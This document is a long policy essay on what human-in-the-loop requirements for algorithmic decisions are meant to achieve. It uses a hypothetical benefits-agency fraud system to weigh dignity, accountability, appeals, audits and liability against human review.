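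French law is more demanding. Under a 2016 act, an agency that bases an individual decision on an algorithm must say so in the decision and explain the algorithm's rules on request. A 2017 decree lists what the explanation must contain, including the weights applied to the situation of the person concerned. The duty has exceptions for protected secrets, including information whose disclosure would hamper the detection of offences. A benefits agency could try to use that exception to keep its fraud-detection software secret.

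The duty to mention the algorithm matters because people who don't know that software played a part are unlikely to ask about it. NL Times reports that a Dutch advisory commission, created partly in response to the childcare scandal, has warned that citizens often don't know that the government is profiling them or what criteria it uses.

### The reviewer as translator

None of these rights helps a claimant who receives an explanation and can't follow it. A human reviewer can help by putting the system's jargon and conclusions into plain words, which is part of what Crootof and colleagues call the interface role. An official might tell the claimant with a score of 87 that the software flagged two house moves and a large deposit, that these led to a check but don't prove fraud, and that a letter from whoever sent the money would help.

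An official has to know what produced a score to explain it. The Dutch staff did not, so any explanation they gave would have been a guess. An official may notice a deposit, reasonably believe that it caused the flag, and tell the claimant so. If the flag came from the house moves, the claimant will spend weeks proving that the deposit was a loan, and the software may flag the next claim because of the moves again.

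A wrong explanation is more dangerous when it comes from a friendly person. Bansal and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people's explanations lead listeners to agree even when the explanations are wrong. The risk remains if a language model drafts the explanation. In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, arguments written after the fact to support an answer also led people to accept more wrong answers.

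The agency can test a translation by removing the fact the official cited and running the software again. If the flag disappears, the fact made a difference, but it may have contributed even if the flag stays. Suppose the deposit and the house moves each added 5 points to the score of 87. Removing either one leaves 82, which is still above the threshold, while removing both leaves 77, which is below it. An accurate translation would then mention both.

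Once the agency has worked out the true explanation for a decision, it can print much of it in a notice. A well-designed notice can list the data used, the facts that mattered most, what would have changed the result, and how to object. The agency can issue the notice in several languages, give every claimant the same quality of explanation, and leave a record that a court can check. An official who only reads the notice aloud adds little for a claimant who could have read it alone.

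A translator can improve on the written notice when the claimant has a difficulty that the notice's author could not foresee. The claimant may not recognise the deposit because the bank recorded it under a company's name, or may think that "undeclared income" means only wages. An official can find this out by asking, and can try another explanation if the first one fails. Claimants who struggle to read, or are too distressed to take in a letter, may need such a conversation to understand the decision. Software that answers questions could do some of this, but some of these claimants would struggle to use it.

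The conversation can also lead to situational correction if the claimant reveals that the deposit was a loan and the official has the power to reopen the claim. Without that power, the official can only tell the claimant to repeat the point on appeal.

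## What other goals do these requirements serve?

Dignity and responsibility are serious reasons to require a human in the loop, and neither depends on the reviewer making decisions more accurate. A claimant may want a person to hear them out even if a printed notice has clearly explained the refusal, because they want respect more than information. Other people want a human reviewer so that somebody will answer for the decision. Lawmakers and agencies also have reasons they are slower to admit, such as protecting jobs.

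### Two arguments from dignity

Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak form of the argument from dignity. In the strong form, letting a machine make an important decision about someone treats that person as an object, and having a human decide itself shows respect. In the weak form, what matters is what the human does, such as hearing the claimant's side or considering circumstances that the software ignores.

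Bygrave (2000) applied the strong form to law in *Minding the machine*, arguing that the mere insult of "being judged by a machine" might be a significant enough effect to bring a decision under the EU's 1995 data protection directive, at least where the person had no reason to expect automation or there was no reasonable justification for it. A considerable number of other people would also have to find the person's feelings reasonable.

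*The right to a human in the loop* (Jones, 2017) examines the historical roots of dignity's role in European law on automated decisions. Crootof and colleagues cite Jones on Europeans' insistence that a human in the loop is a fundamental right. Calling it a fundamental right suits the strong form, since an agency can't normally set aside such a right just because a machine would do the job better.

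The two forms require different things of the benefits agency:

| Arrangement | Does it meet the strong form? | Does it meet the weak form? |
|---|---|---|
| An official reads each flagged file and decides, but never contacts the claimant | Yes | Only if the file shows the claimant's circumstances |
| The software refuses claims, and an official hears anyone who complains | No | Yes, for those who complain |
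| An official signs every refusal without reading the file | No, because the software has in effect decided | No |
| The software records the claimant's side of the story and reassesses the claim | No | Possibly |

In most cases, British law now allows automated refusals, with a person listening afterwards. This can satisfy the weak form but not the strong one.

The strong form also implies an objection to decisions that favor the claimant. If the software flags 1,500 of the 10,000 claims, it has also assessed the 8,500 that the agency pays. Hardly anyone feels insulted by a prompt payment, and Bygrave thought it extremely doubtful that the 1995 rule covered purely beneficial decisions. Supporters can reply that the insult lies in having a machine decide *against* you, much as a punishment requires more ceremony than a gift. That position is coherent, but it is narrower than an objection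 to all automated decisions.

### Zarsky's objection and the replies

Zarsky (2017), in *Incompatible*, argued that the GDPR's treatment of automated decisions is incompatible with the prospects of analysing very large data sets. In an earlier article quoted by Crootof and colleagues, Zarsky called the strong view of dignity "neo-Luddite" and "anachronistic". Zarsky suggested protecting dignity by assuring people that the process is precise, effective and free of discrimination.

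Calling a view old-fashioned does not show that it is wrong, but people may feel insulted by machine decisions only until they get used to them. Under Bygrave's test, the insult would then carry less legal weight as fewer people found it reasonable, so supporters of the strong form need a reason that doesn't depend on habit.

Human-in-the-loop requirements can also ensure that the people who judge are themselves open to judgement. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that this should be so in a democracy. A juror who convicts a defendant knows that they could one day be on trial themselves, so the verdict is a form of self-rule. A machine cannot be put on trial, and they conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

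Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, call this a "deontic" reason, one based on duty rather than results. It would justify keeping some judgements human even if machines became better by every practical measure. They add that the ability to imagine oneself in the other person's place makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate it even in principle.

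Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal serves other goals, which AI judges might achieve in other ways. For example, the thought of standing trial under the same rules may keep a human judge from being cruel, while strict limits on sentences might restrain an AI judge. Role reversal would then be necessary only while judges are human. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez can answer this objection only if role reversal is valuable in itself, apart from the good behaviour it encourages.

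Their argument also fits some decisions better than others. A benefits official could lose their job and have to claim benefits, but an official who decides asylum claims is usually a citizen whom the state can't deport, so those roles can't easily reverse, although the stakes are higher. Mercy also requires discretion. If the statute orders the agency to refuse anyone with undeclared wages, even a merciful official must refuse them.

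Bygrave's later work, *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights*, uses innate dignity differently, as the basis for a person's entitlement to understand their surroundings and their own place in them. Bygrave defends this entitlement, together with the ability to exercise it, as "cognitive sovereignty". But an automated decision could respect the entitlement if it were well explained. Human officials could also violate it by leaving their decisions unexplained. Bygrave gives the example of French families who could not tell how officials allocated childcare places, because the officials favoured people they knew.

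### Why accuracy figures cannot settle the matter

If the agency bought software that made no mistakes, the weak form would lose some of its force, because hearing the claimant would no longer correct any errors, though the claimant might still value being heard. The strong form would be unaffected, because it doesn't depend on the software being wrong.

Accuracy figures can still show how many more errors result from requiring review for the sake of dignity. If review raises the agency's errors from 1,000 to 1,150, a legislature that requires it for this reason accepts 150 more wrong decisions. Some of those may be false accusations of fraud, which also affront dignity. Crootof and colleagues point out that protecting dignity in one way may have to be balanced against other harms to dignity. A legislator could therefore accept the strong form and still decide that review does too much harm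 in a particular programme.

### When is it fair to blame the reviewer?

Some laws require a human in the loop so that someone is answerable when a decision goes wrong. Crootof and colleagues think this can be legitimate if the person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. A doctor who receives a suggestion from a program, examines the patient and chooses the treatment may meet all four conditions.

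Suppose the benefits agency gives one experienced official a 37.5-hour week to review 1,500 flagged claims, or 90 seconds each. The official has good judgement and can reverse any flag, but lacks time. It would be fair to blame them for ignoring a note at the top of a file that says "deposit was a loan", but not for missing the same information on page 40.

Crootof and colleagues, following earlier work, use the term "liability sponge" for a person who takes the blame without having had real control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes a related problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system and the people who designed, bought or managed it. Elish stresses that this can happen without anybody planning it, partly because news reports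 about accidents tend to focus on the operator.

Crootof and colleagues give the example of the US Navy destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with another vessel on 21 August 2017, killing ten sailors and injuring 48. Its new navigation system had been prone to errors, so the captain was using it in manual mode, not knowing that this removed several safeguards and let sailors transfer steering between stations without realising it. The display showed which station had control, but the type was so small that neither helmsman noticed it was the wrong one.

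The Navy found the captain at fault and brought a homicide charge. It also committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers. According to a 2019 ProPublica investigation that Crootof and colleagues quote, nobody responsible for developing or deploying the technology had faced any known consequences.

The captain had authority over the ship and chose the manual mode, so it was fair to hold the captain partly responsible. But the captain lacked essential information about what that mode did, and punishing one officer could not make the display easier to read. After surveying its crews, the Navy decided to replace the touchscreens with physical wheels and throttles.

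Sometimes the operator is at fault, but not alone. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) examines the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona in March 2018. The safety driver had been looking down for about six seconds before the impact. The car's system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but misclassified her, and it warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before. An attentive driver might have braked in time. But Uber expected the driver to hover hands and feet over the controls without touching them, and the driver had been given nothing to do for the previous 19 minutes. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company.

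Blame also changes how people review decisions. If the benefits agency reprimands officials for every fraud they miss but never for wrongly refusing a claim, the officials will probably refuse more claims without judging them any better.

### A trade-off between responsibility and explanation

An agency needs to know what a person contributed to a decision before it can make them answerable for it. Chiodo and colleagues argue that as the person becomes more involved, their contribution becomes harder to identify, while the decision becomes easier to explain.

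They borrow an idea from the theory of computation, in which a program can pause and put a question to an outside source of answers, called an oracle. Here the oracle is the human. A question is "real" if different answers leave different sets of results possible. The power to stop the program altogether does not count as a real question. This gives them three main arrangements:

| Arrangement | Real questions | At the benefits agency | Is the person's contribution clear? | How much of the process is visible? |
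|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | The official can only let a refusal through or stop it | Yes | Very little |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | The official chooses between refusal, part payment and full payment | Yes | The last step |
| Involved interaction | Several, with no fixed limit | The official answers questions about the deposit, the address and the job, and the software recalculates after each answer | Often not | Many of the steps |

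In mathematical terms, the program in trivial monitoring computes a *total function*, so it can produce a result for every input without the human. Endpoint action is a *many-one reduction*, in which the program turns the whole problem into one question for the human and outputs the answer. Involved interaction is a *Turing reduction*, in which the program can send the human many questions and continue computing after each answer.

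Every question reveals something about what the program is doing, so one large black box becomes several smaller ones. But the effect of each answer also comes to depend on the others. Suppose three officials each answer one question about a claim, and the software refuses the claim if at least two answers count against the claimant. All three answers count against the claimant, and all three are wrong. Each official can truthfully say that the software would have refused the claim even if they had answered correctly. The agency has a complete record of how the refusal came about, but it can't identify one official whose mistake made the difference.

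Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable, which is probably too strong. They infer it from how the arrangements are structured and do not measure how often the problem arises. An agency that records every answer can often find which one made the difference by changing answers and running the software again. This fails in cases like that of the three officials, or when an early answer determines which questions come later.

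The trade-off still matters to a legislature that wants both an accountable official and an understandable decision. When an official makes a single final choice, it is easy to name who decided, but that official may have seen almost nothing of how the software reached its output. The official may therefore deserve the least blame under the arrangement that makes blame easiest to assign.

### Emergency control and deliberate delay

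A person may also be there to take over when the system fails, as a pilot does when an autopilot sends a plane into a dive. At the benefits agency, a faulty update might cause the software to flag 6,000 claims in a month instead of the usual 1,500. Someone must notice the jump, have the authority to stop the refusals and know how to process claims by hand. That person doesn't need to review individual claims while the software works normally, but does need regular practice at taking over. Jones argues in work on the law of automation that people will always be in the loop somewhere, and that lawmakers overlook how people and machines depend on each other.

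A human-in-the-loop requirement can also serve to slow a system down deliberately. Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators could require a person to approve each trade in high-frequency financial markets, where computers now buy and sell faster than anyone can follow. If an official at the benefits agency can sign only 40 refusals a day, a faulty update can cause at most 40 wrongful refusals a day, even if the official never finds an error. But if the agency withholds payment until the official decides, honest claimants have to wait too.

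### Protecting jobs in the name of accuracy

A human-in-the-loop requirement can also preserve jobs. Crootof and colleagues find it predictable that the American Medical Association, which represents doctors, prefers "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", because the former emphasises helping people instead of replacing them. They also cite Frank Pasquale's argument that meaningful work matters for people's self-worth and for the government of communities, and that wages pay for the spending the economy depends on. These reasons are legitimate, but they concern the reviewer's interests, which may conflict with those of the patient or claimant.

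People who want human review in order to protect jobs may find it easier to argue for it by pointing to errors. Suppose a staff association at the benefits agency argues that officials must review every flag because the software flags 600 honest claimants. Officials clear 240 of these flags and leave 360. A supplier then offers software that would flag only 300 honest claimants without review, and the agency can afford the officials or the new software, but not both. If both options catch fraud equally well, the goal of error correction favours the new software, because it would spare 60 more honest claimants.

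The association might still have a good objection about errors. The supplier's figures may not hold up in practice, for instance, or the officials may be better at noticing when an update goes wrong. A trial could test both claims. If the association would want to keep the reviewers whatever the trial showed, error correction is probably not its main goal. The legislature could then debate openly whether saving the jobs is worth 60 more wrongful accusations.

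### The reviewer as proof that something was done

Some reviewers are there mainly so that an agency or a legislature can say a human is involved. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop currently serve this purpose, though they do not measure how many. Using reviewers this way is tempting because a human overseer can make government software seem more legitimate, as one did in Waldman and Martin's experiment.

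Humanwashing means using the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without explaining what the human does. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare it to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. They argue that the law can encourage humanwashing. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission later withdrew, excluded systems in which a human played a role, so companies had a reason to claim that a human played a role in theirs.

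They also blame the word "loop". In robotics, a control loop carries information from sensors to a controller and instructions back to the machine. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague in the loop only means telling them what is happening, usually without expecting them to act. An agency can therefore say an official is "in the loop", which suggests control, when the official only receives a copy of each decision.

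Wilson and colleagues propose asking what effect the human is supposed to have and whether there is evidence of it. If the human has no evident effect on the decisions, they consider humanwashing likely. This test works well for claims about error correction, but it could be unfair to a reviewer whose purpose is to protect dignity. An official who reads every file, hears every claimant and agrees with the software each time has changed no outcomes, but may have given claimants what the strong form requires. If the agency tells the public that the official is there to catch mistakes, however, it should be able to show how many the official has caught.

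## Which goals are better served by other means?

Reviewing all 10,000 claims would take one official at the benefits agency about a year. Depending on its goal, the agency might make better use of that year by testing its software, hearing appeals or investigating a sample of claims for bias.

### Testing and selective review

The agency can start improving the software's performance before using it on new claims. Suppose it runs the software on 1,000 past claims that officials have investigated thoroughly, and finds 100 errors. The estimated error rate is then 10 percent, give or take about two points. The test may also show why some errors occur. If 20 of the 100 arise because the software counts money from relatives abroad as income, the same flaw probably causes about 200 of the 1,000 errors in a full caseload. Engineers can remove all 200 with one change, while a reviewer would have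 to notice the same mistake 200 times and start again the next year.

Testing still requires people, because somebody has to establish the right answers. It also covers only the conditions of the test. If a bank later changes how it labels transfers, the software may start making mistakes that testing on past claims could not have revealed.

Once the software is in use, officials can limit their review to the claims it is unsure about. Suppose it is unsure about 2,000 claims and gets 600 of them wrong, but gets only 400 of the other 8,000 wrong. Suppose also that, in either group, officials correct 40 percent of the errors they review and overturn 5 percent of the correct outputs.

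| Claims | Software's errors | Errors repaired | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 on which the software is unsure | 600 | 240 | 70 | 430 |
| 8,000 on which it is confident | 400 | 160 | 380 | 620 |
| All 10,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 450 | 1,050 |

Having a person review every claim raises the number of errors from 1,000 to 1,050. If the same person reviews only the 2,000 uncertain claims, the number falls to 830, and the review takes a fifth of the time. This reviewer is eight times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one. They therefore correct more errors than they introduce among the uncertain claims, where correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 7 to 3, but introduce more than they correct among the confident ones, where the ratio is 19 to 1.

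The method fails if the software is often wrong when its confidence is high, and the mostly confidence-based rules that Shi and colleagues tried brought no gain on average. The agency should therefore also check a random sample of the high-confidence outputs.

An agency may have reasons besides uncertainty to send a claim to a person. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes judging data-driven rules by individualization, uncertainty and harm. The agency could adapt these factors to sort its claims. An official would then also see a claim if the claimant reported a fact that the software could not record, or if a refusal would make a family lose its home. In the second case, the official may be no more accurate than usual, but a mistake would do more harm.

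### Notice and appeal

The claimant is often the person best placed to correct an error, because they know, for example, that a deposit was a loan. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process. American proposals at the time concentrated on measures that act on whole systems before anyone is harmed, and Kaminski and Urban want the right to contest in addition to these.

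They classify ways of contesting a decision along two axes. A law can lay down precise rules or open standards, and it can concentrate on procedure or give people substantive rights. At the benefits agency, the four combinations might look like this:

| | Procedure | Substantive right |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | The agency must answer an objection within 30 days | The agency must disregard a deposit if the claimant produces a signed loan agreement |
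| **Standard** | The agency must give the claimant a fair chance to respond | The agency must reverse a refusal that is unreasonable in the circumstances |

Precise rules are quick to apply, even to thousands of objections. However, a claimant whose sister lent the money without a written agreement would lose under the rule about loans but might win under the standard. The standard takes longer to apply, and its results depend more on who applies it.

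An appeal also has to allow new facts. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* recommends that people be able to raise anything relevant to the legal test, including factors the automated process left out. Otherwise the agency could reconsider a refusal by just running the same software on the same data again.

### How many people appeal

Some of the best figures on how often people use such rights come from American health insurance. In 2024, insurers in Medicare Advantage, which provides private plans mainly for older people, wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests to approve treatment in advance. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, found that patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials. Insurers at least partly reversed their decision in 80.7 percent of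 those appeals.

Appeals changed about 380,000 denials, while 3.6 million went unchallenged. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so most of the unchallenged denials may have been correct. But if even one in ten was wrong, insurers left about 360,000 mistakes uncorrected, nearly as many as the denials changed on appeal. Some appeals may also have succeeded because they supplied paperwork missing from the original request.

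Appeals are much rarer for plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) counts about 85 million denied claims for in-network care that patients had already received. Consumers appealed fewer than 1 percent of these denials, and insurers upheld 66 percent of those appealed. Many denials concerned duplicate claims or missing information, which may not be worth an appeal. But many people also don't know their rights. In a 2023 survey, only 40 percent of consumers believed they could appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51 percent were unsure.

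*Toward Empowering AI Governance with Redress Mechanisms* divides seeking redress into four steps: starting the process, finding the right avenue, collecting evidence, and receiving and responding to the decision. People can give up at any step. If 70 percent of those who reached each step completed it, about 24 percent of claimants would complete all four.

If the benefits agency wrongly refused 600 honest claimants and they appealed at the Medicare Advantage rate, 69 would appeal. If four in five of them won, the agency would correct about 55 refusals. A reviewer who clears 40 percent of wrong flags would correct 240 of the 600. Appeals also don't catch the 400 frauds the software misses, because nobody appeals against a payment they should not have received.

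A law can strengthen appeals by making some steps happen without a request from the claimant. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and marketplace insurance have no such step. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67 percent of the denials that people appealed, compared with 47 percent in Medicaid managed care and 43 percent in the marketplace. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that automatic review gives insurers a reason to examine the first appeal more closely. That could explain the higher reversal rate, but it is unproven because the three markets differ in other ways.

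### Audits, public rules and liability

For bias correction, an audit can show a pattern that no reviewer could see in a single file. Suppose investigators pick 150 of the agency's 1,500 flagged claims at random and find that 60 of the flags were wrong, 40 in group B and 20 in group A. If the software treated the two equally large groups alike, a random sample would put 40 or more of the 60 in group B less than 1 percent of the time. Engineers can then look for the cause, and might correct the data on foreign transfers or train the software to predict proven fraud instead of overpayment. The audit is expensive because investigators must establish the truth about each claim, and the agency must know which group each claimant belongs to.

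Public rules can supply the part of a justification that a refusal letter leaves out, such as why two house moves in a year should count as a sign of fraud. If the agency has to publish a draft of that rule and answer objections, it must defend the rule once on behalf of all claimants. An official must still check that the grounds for refusal hold in each case.

To make its decisions comprehensible, the agency could replace a complicated model with a ten-entry scorecard and print the relevant entries in each notice. This may reduce accuracy. If the scorecard made 1,040 errors instead of 1,000, the legislature would have to decide whether having a system that claimants can understand justifies 40 more errors. The legislature should not expect the scorecard to help reviewers catch errors, since people in the apartment-price experiment understood the simpler model better but were no more likely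 to correct its large mistake.

Responsibility can rest with whoever chose or built the system. Green describes the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed careless investigators, although the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Because the chief and the companies put such a system into use, Green considers them more responsible than the investigators. Green would still hold operators accountable for oversight they could reasonably be expected to provide.

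Liability gives the deployer a financial reason to prevent errors, but only if the errors come to light. If the benefits agency owed $2,000 for every wrongful refusal, 600 of them would cost it $1.2 million, and halving them would save $600,000. If only 55 claimants won appeals, the agency would pay $110,000, and halving the errors would save $55,000. Better software might then cost more than the compensation.

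### Green's institutional oversight

Green would move the main check from individual decisions to the choice of software. In the first stage of this "institutional oversight", an agency would have to justify in writing its use of any algorithm. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the algorithm is. Green cites predictive policing and police facial recognition as uses that critics want banned. Reliable human review would not remove the injustice that critics see in these uses, and it could make the uses harder to oppose.

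For other uses, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Green calls an algorithm trustworthy if rigorous tests show that it is accurate and fair, and if its code, data and development are open to examination, with a stricter standard for higher stakes. A trustworthy algorithm may make most or all of the decisions that need little discretion. People alone should make decisions that need a lot of discretion if the algorithm is untrustworthy. In mixed cases, people decide by default, and the algorithm may assist them only if research shows a benefit. The benefits agency's software might therefore be allowed to identify undeclared wages but not to judge whether someone made "reasonable efforts" to find work.

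The agency must show that people and software can work together. Green suggests laboratory tests with members of the public, then with practitioners, and continued monitoring of overrides after the launch. The second stage is public approval. Since 2018, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have needed the city council's consent before using surveillance technology. They must also publish a report on its uses and effects, which the council discusses at an open meeting.

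This proposal requires evidence that human review works, which most laws do not. But it places the burden of proof on the algorithm and doesn't require the same evidence about the officials the algorithm would replace. If those officials make 1,400 errors a year and the algorithm would make 1,000, delaying it by a year results in 400 more errors. Green replies that an agency can reform its existing process in other ways while it waits.

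Public approval, for example through a vote, can make an agency's choice more legitimate without making it more accurate. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes after pressure from residents. People made the decisions instead and found defective pipes far less often.

### Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision

The Flint case comes from *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020), which examines whether people should have a right to a human decision when the state grants benefits or uses coercion. The paper begins with the sympathetic example of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. A conscientious official discovered the mistake.

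Huq argues that correcting a machine's mistake in one case doesn't show that human review reduces errors overall. Reviewers also make mistakes, and undeserving people can appeal too. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who object to grades their children deserved and persuade a human to raise them.

Whether this cancels out the benefit depends on who appeals. The software flags 600 honest and 900 dishonest claimants. If 11.5 percent of each group appeals, the agency hears 69 honest appeals and about 103 dishonest ones. If it grants four-fifths of the honest appeals and a tenth of the dishonest ones, it corrects about 55 errors and makes about 10. But if 5 percent of the honest claimants and 25 percent of the dishonest ones appeal, the agency corrects 24 errors and makes 22 or 23 at the same grant rates.

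Huq adds that new facts matter less when a statute lists everything that counts, and that repairing individual cases may let an agency keep using bad software. If the software lacks important data, supplying it is the better remedy. Huq therefore proposes an enforceable "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the software must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry performance standards. It must also respect due process, privacy and equality. Under this right, a claimant could argue that the software misreads foreign transfers, and a court could order a correction that helps everyone.

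Huq would not use machines where there is nothing suitable to predict, or where the decision calls for moral judgement. Solove and Matsumi object that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. Huq and his critics thus disagree partly about how many decisions are moral ones. Solove and Matsumi also observe that people often review algorithmic output badly, so their argument is a stronger case for having people make decisions than for having them check software.

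A harder problem is that even a well-calibrated system can get an honest claimant's case wrong. Huq points out that criminal law also tolerates some wrongful convictions, since it requires proof only beyond reasonable doubt. But a convicted person can usually appeal on the facts of their own case. Someone with one refusal letter also can't tell whether the software is wrong 1 percent or 20 percent of the time. They would need data and experts to prove poor calibration, so enforcing a right to a well-calibrated system would depend heavily on regulators or group lawsuits. Better data also can't always include a fact that a claimant first mentions by phone.

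### Lobel's case for barring human intervention

Lobel (2024) goes further in *Automation Rights*, arguing that people should have a right to demand AI that outperforms humans and that organisations should have a duty to use it. Under this proposal, the law would prohibit human intervention in some circumstances. Lobel observes that legislators are most inclined to require a human when the stakes are high, even where automation performs better, and that hardly any laws require automation.

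The comparison would cover performance, access, opacity, the ability to trace failures, the prospects for improvement, and liability. Lobel thinks people now judge machines by their failures alone, partly because they prefer what they are used to. In 2023 and 2024, California's governor vetoed bills that would have required human safety operators in self-driving trucks. Lobel supports the 2023 veto because a human override could make the trucks less safe. Lobel would deal with lost jobs separately, through measures such as retraining and social welfare.

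The bail study, in which about 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, gives some support to the argument for banning overrides. A ban would also prevent the 50 extra errors that the benefits agency makes when it reviews every claim. But even when the goal is accuracy, a complete ban often goes too far. At the agency, it would leave 1,000 errors, while reviewing only the uncertain claims would leave 830.

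Lobel's examples also don't justify a ban. Aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if they have accurate instruments and use autopilot. But the pilots remain in the cockpit and can take over in an emergency, so this rule restricts human control without removing it. Lobel also cites a study in which algorithmic tools improved the work of child-welfare caseworkers. This supports giving caseworkers the software, but doesn't show that the software would do better without them. An official estimate that human error causes 94 percent of serious crashes doesn't establish how many crashes automated cars would avoid, or what new ones they would cause.

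None of the six comparisons concerns dignity. Lobel notes that patients in experiments would give up better care to have a human decide, and treats this as an irrational fear that current laws have probably encouraged. Someone who believes that being judged by a machine is an insult in itself would call the patients' choice reasonable. A law that barred human intervention would prevent reviewers' mistakes, but it would also override that choice.

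### What defenders of review can reply

Each alternative to human review leaves some wrong decisions uncorrected. An audit can find that the software wrongly flags one group twice as often as another, but it doesn't correct the decisions about people outside the sample. Limits that people set in advance have a similar weakness. Baum and Laux point out that such limits shape the process rather than the individual decision.

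Appeals help only the people who file them, and tests can't account for later changes. Staff at the Allegheny County hotline limited the damage from faulty scores that an annual audit might not have found for months.

Crootof and colleagues instead argue that lawmakers should regulate the whole system of human and machine rather than carelessly inserting a person. Much of the evidence against human review concerns people with too little time, information or training. Green is sceptical of human oversight but cites evidence that people work better with an algorithm if they must make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion.

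These are good reasons not to rely on any one alternative, but weaker reasons to review every case. Suppose a faulty update makes the software flag four times as many claims as usual, so that the fault causes about three-quarters of the flags. An official who checked ten randomly chosen flags a day would typically find seven or eight caused by the fault on the first day.

### Combining the measures

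The measures work better together because each can supply what another lacks. Successful appeals give engineers specific mistakes to look for, and random audits find mistakes in the cases of people who never appeal. Both reveal errors that a deployer may have to pay for.

In the example, reviewing all 10,000 claims at ten minutes each takes about 1,670 hours and leaves 1,050 errors. The agency could divide a similar number of hours differently. The table is based on the assumptions that testing finds the flaw with foreign transfers, that the software was confident about the 200 affected claims, and that people appeal at the Medicare Advantage rate.

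| Measure | Hours | Effect on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | 500 | 200 fewer |
| Review of 2,000 uncertain claims, at ten minutes each | 333 | 170 fewer |
| Random audit of 300 claims, at one hour each | 300 | Few repaired directly, but reveals new faults and gaps between groups |
| About 140 appeals, at three hours each | 420 | About 20 fewer |
| **Total** | **1,553** | **About 610 left** |

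If testing found nothing, about 810 errors would remain, which is still fewer than after reviewing every claim. These figures depend on invented assumptions, and hours of work are not the only burden. Claimants spend their own time on appeals, public consultation delays useful software, and audits that compare groups require sensitive data. An agency with only 200 claims a year might spend less by having a good official decide them all.

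The last table compares the options goal by goal. It includes dignity because a legislature may want a human to decide or listen even if other means serve every other goal better.

| Goal | What a reviewer can add | What serves it better | What remains for a person to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance improvement | Better decisions where the software is unsure or the reviewer knows more | Testing before use, and selective review | Establish the right answers for tests; decide the uncertain claims |
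| Error correction | A check before a refusal takes effect, including for people who would never appeal | Clear notice and an easy appeal, with automatic referral where the stakes are high | Hear the claimant and act on facts that the software lacked |
| Bias correction | Allowance for a known flaw in the software | Audits of outcomes by group, followed by changes to the data or target | Decide which differences are unjustified and find their cause |
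| Justification | Grounds that apply to this claimant | Publicly adopted rules and reasons, for the choice of criteria | Check that the grounds hold in this case, and pay the claim if they do not |
| Comprehensibility | Answers to questions that a notice did not foresee | Simpler models and better notices | Talk to people who cannot use the notice |
| Responsibility | Someone to answer for choices within the reviewer's control | Liability for the provider or deployer | Answer for the decision to use the software |
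| Dignity | A human decision or a hearing | For the strong form, nothing; for the weak form, a hearing on appeal may be enough | Decide the claim, or listen to the claimant with the power to change the result |

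## How should a law be drafted so that its goal is clear?

A reviewer who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while one who explains decisions needs to understand the software but doesn't need that power. Crootof and colleagues therefore advise lawmakers to decide the reviewer's purpose before deciding the reviewer's powers. If lawmakers don't want to choose a purpose, they can require whoever designs or uses the system to state one. Crootof and colleagues suggest lighter supervision for those who defend their answer well. Those who refuse to answer, or answer falsely, could face fines or a presumption of bad faith in court.

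If a statute requires only that "a human shall review each decision", a benefits agency can arguably comply by assigning an official who glances at each refusal and has no power to stop it.

### What the reviewer needs for each goal

The entries in this table are inferences from the evidence on each goal.

| Goal | Authority | Information | Time and training | Independence | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
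| Performance improvement | Decide the kinds of claim on which officials help | The file, and the software's known weaknesses | Time to reach a view; feedback on past decisions | A first view formed before seeing the output | Total errors of software alone, officials alone and both together |
| Error correction | Reverse an output before it takes effect | The whole file, and a way to reach the claimant | Time to read and call; practice on real software errors | No penalty for honest overrides | Share of wrong outputs caught, and of correct ones overturned |
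| Bias correction | Order changes to data, rules or software | Final outcomes by group, across many cases | Time away from single claims; training in statistics and discrimination law | A post outside the unit that runs the software | Gap between groups in wrongful refusals |
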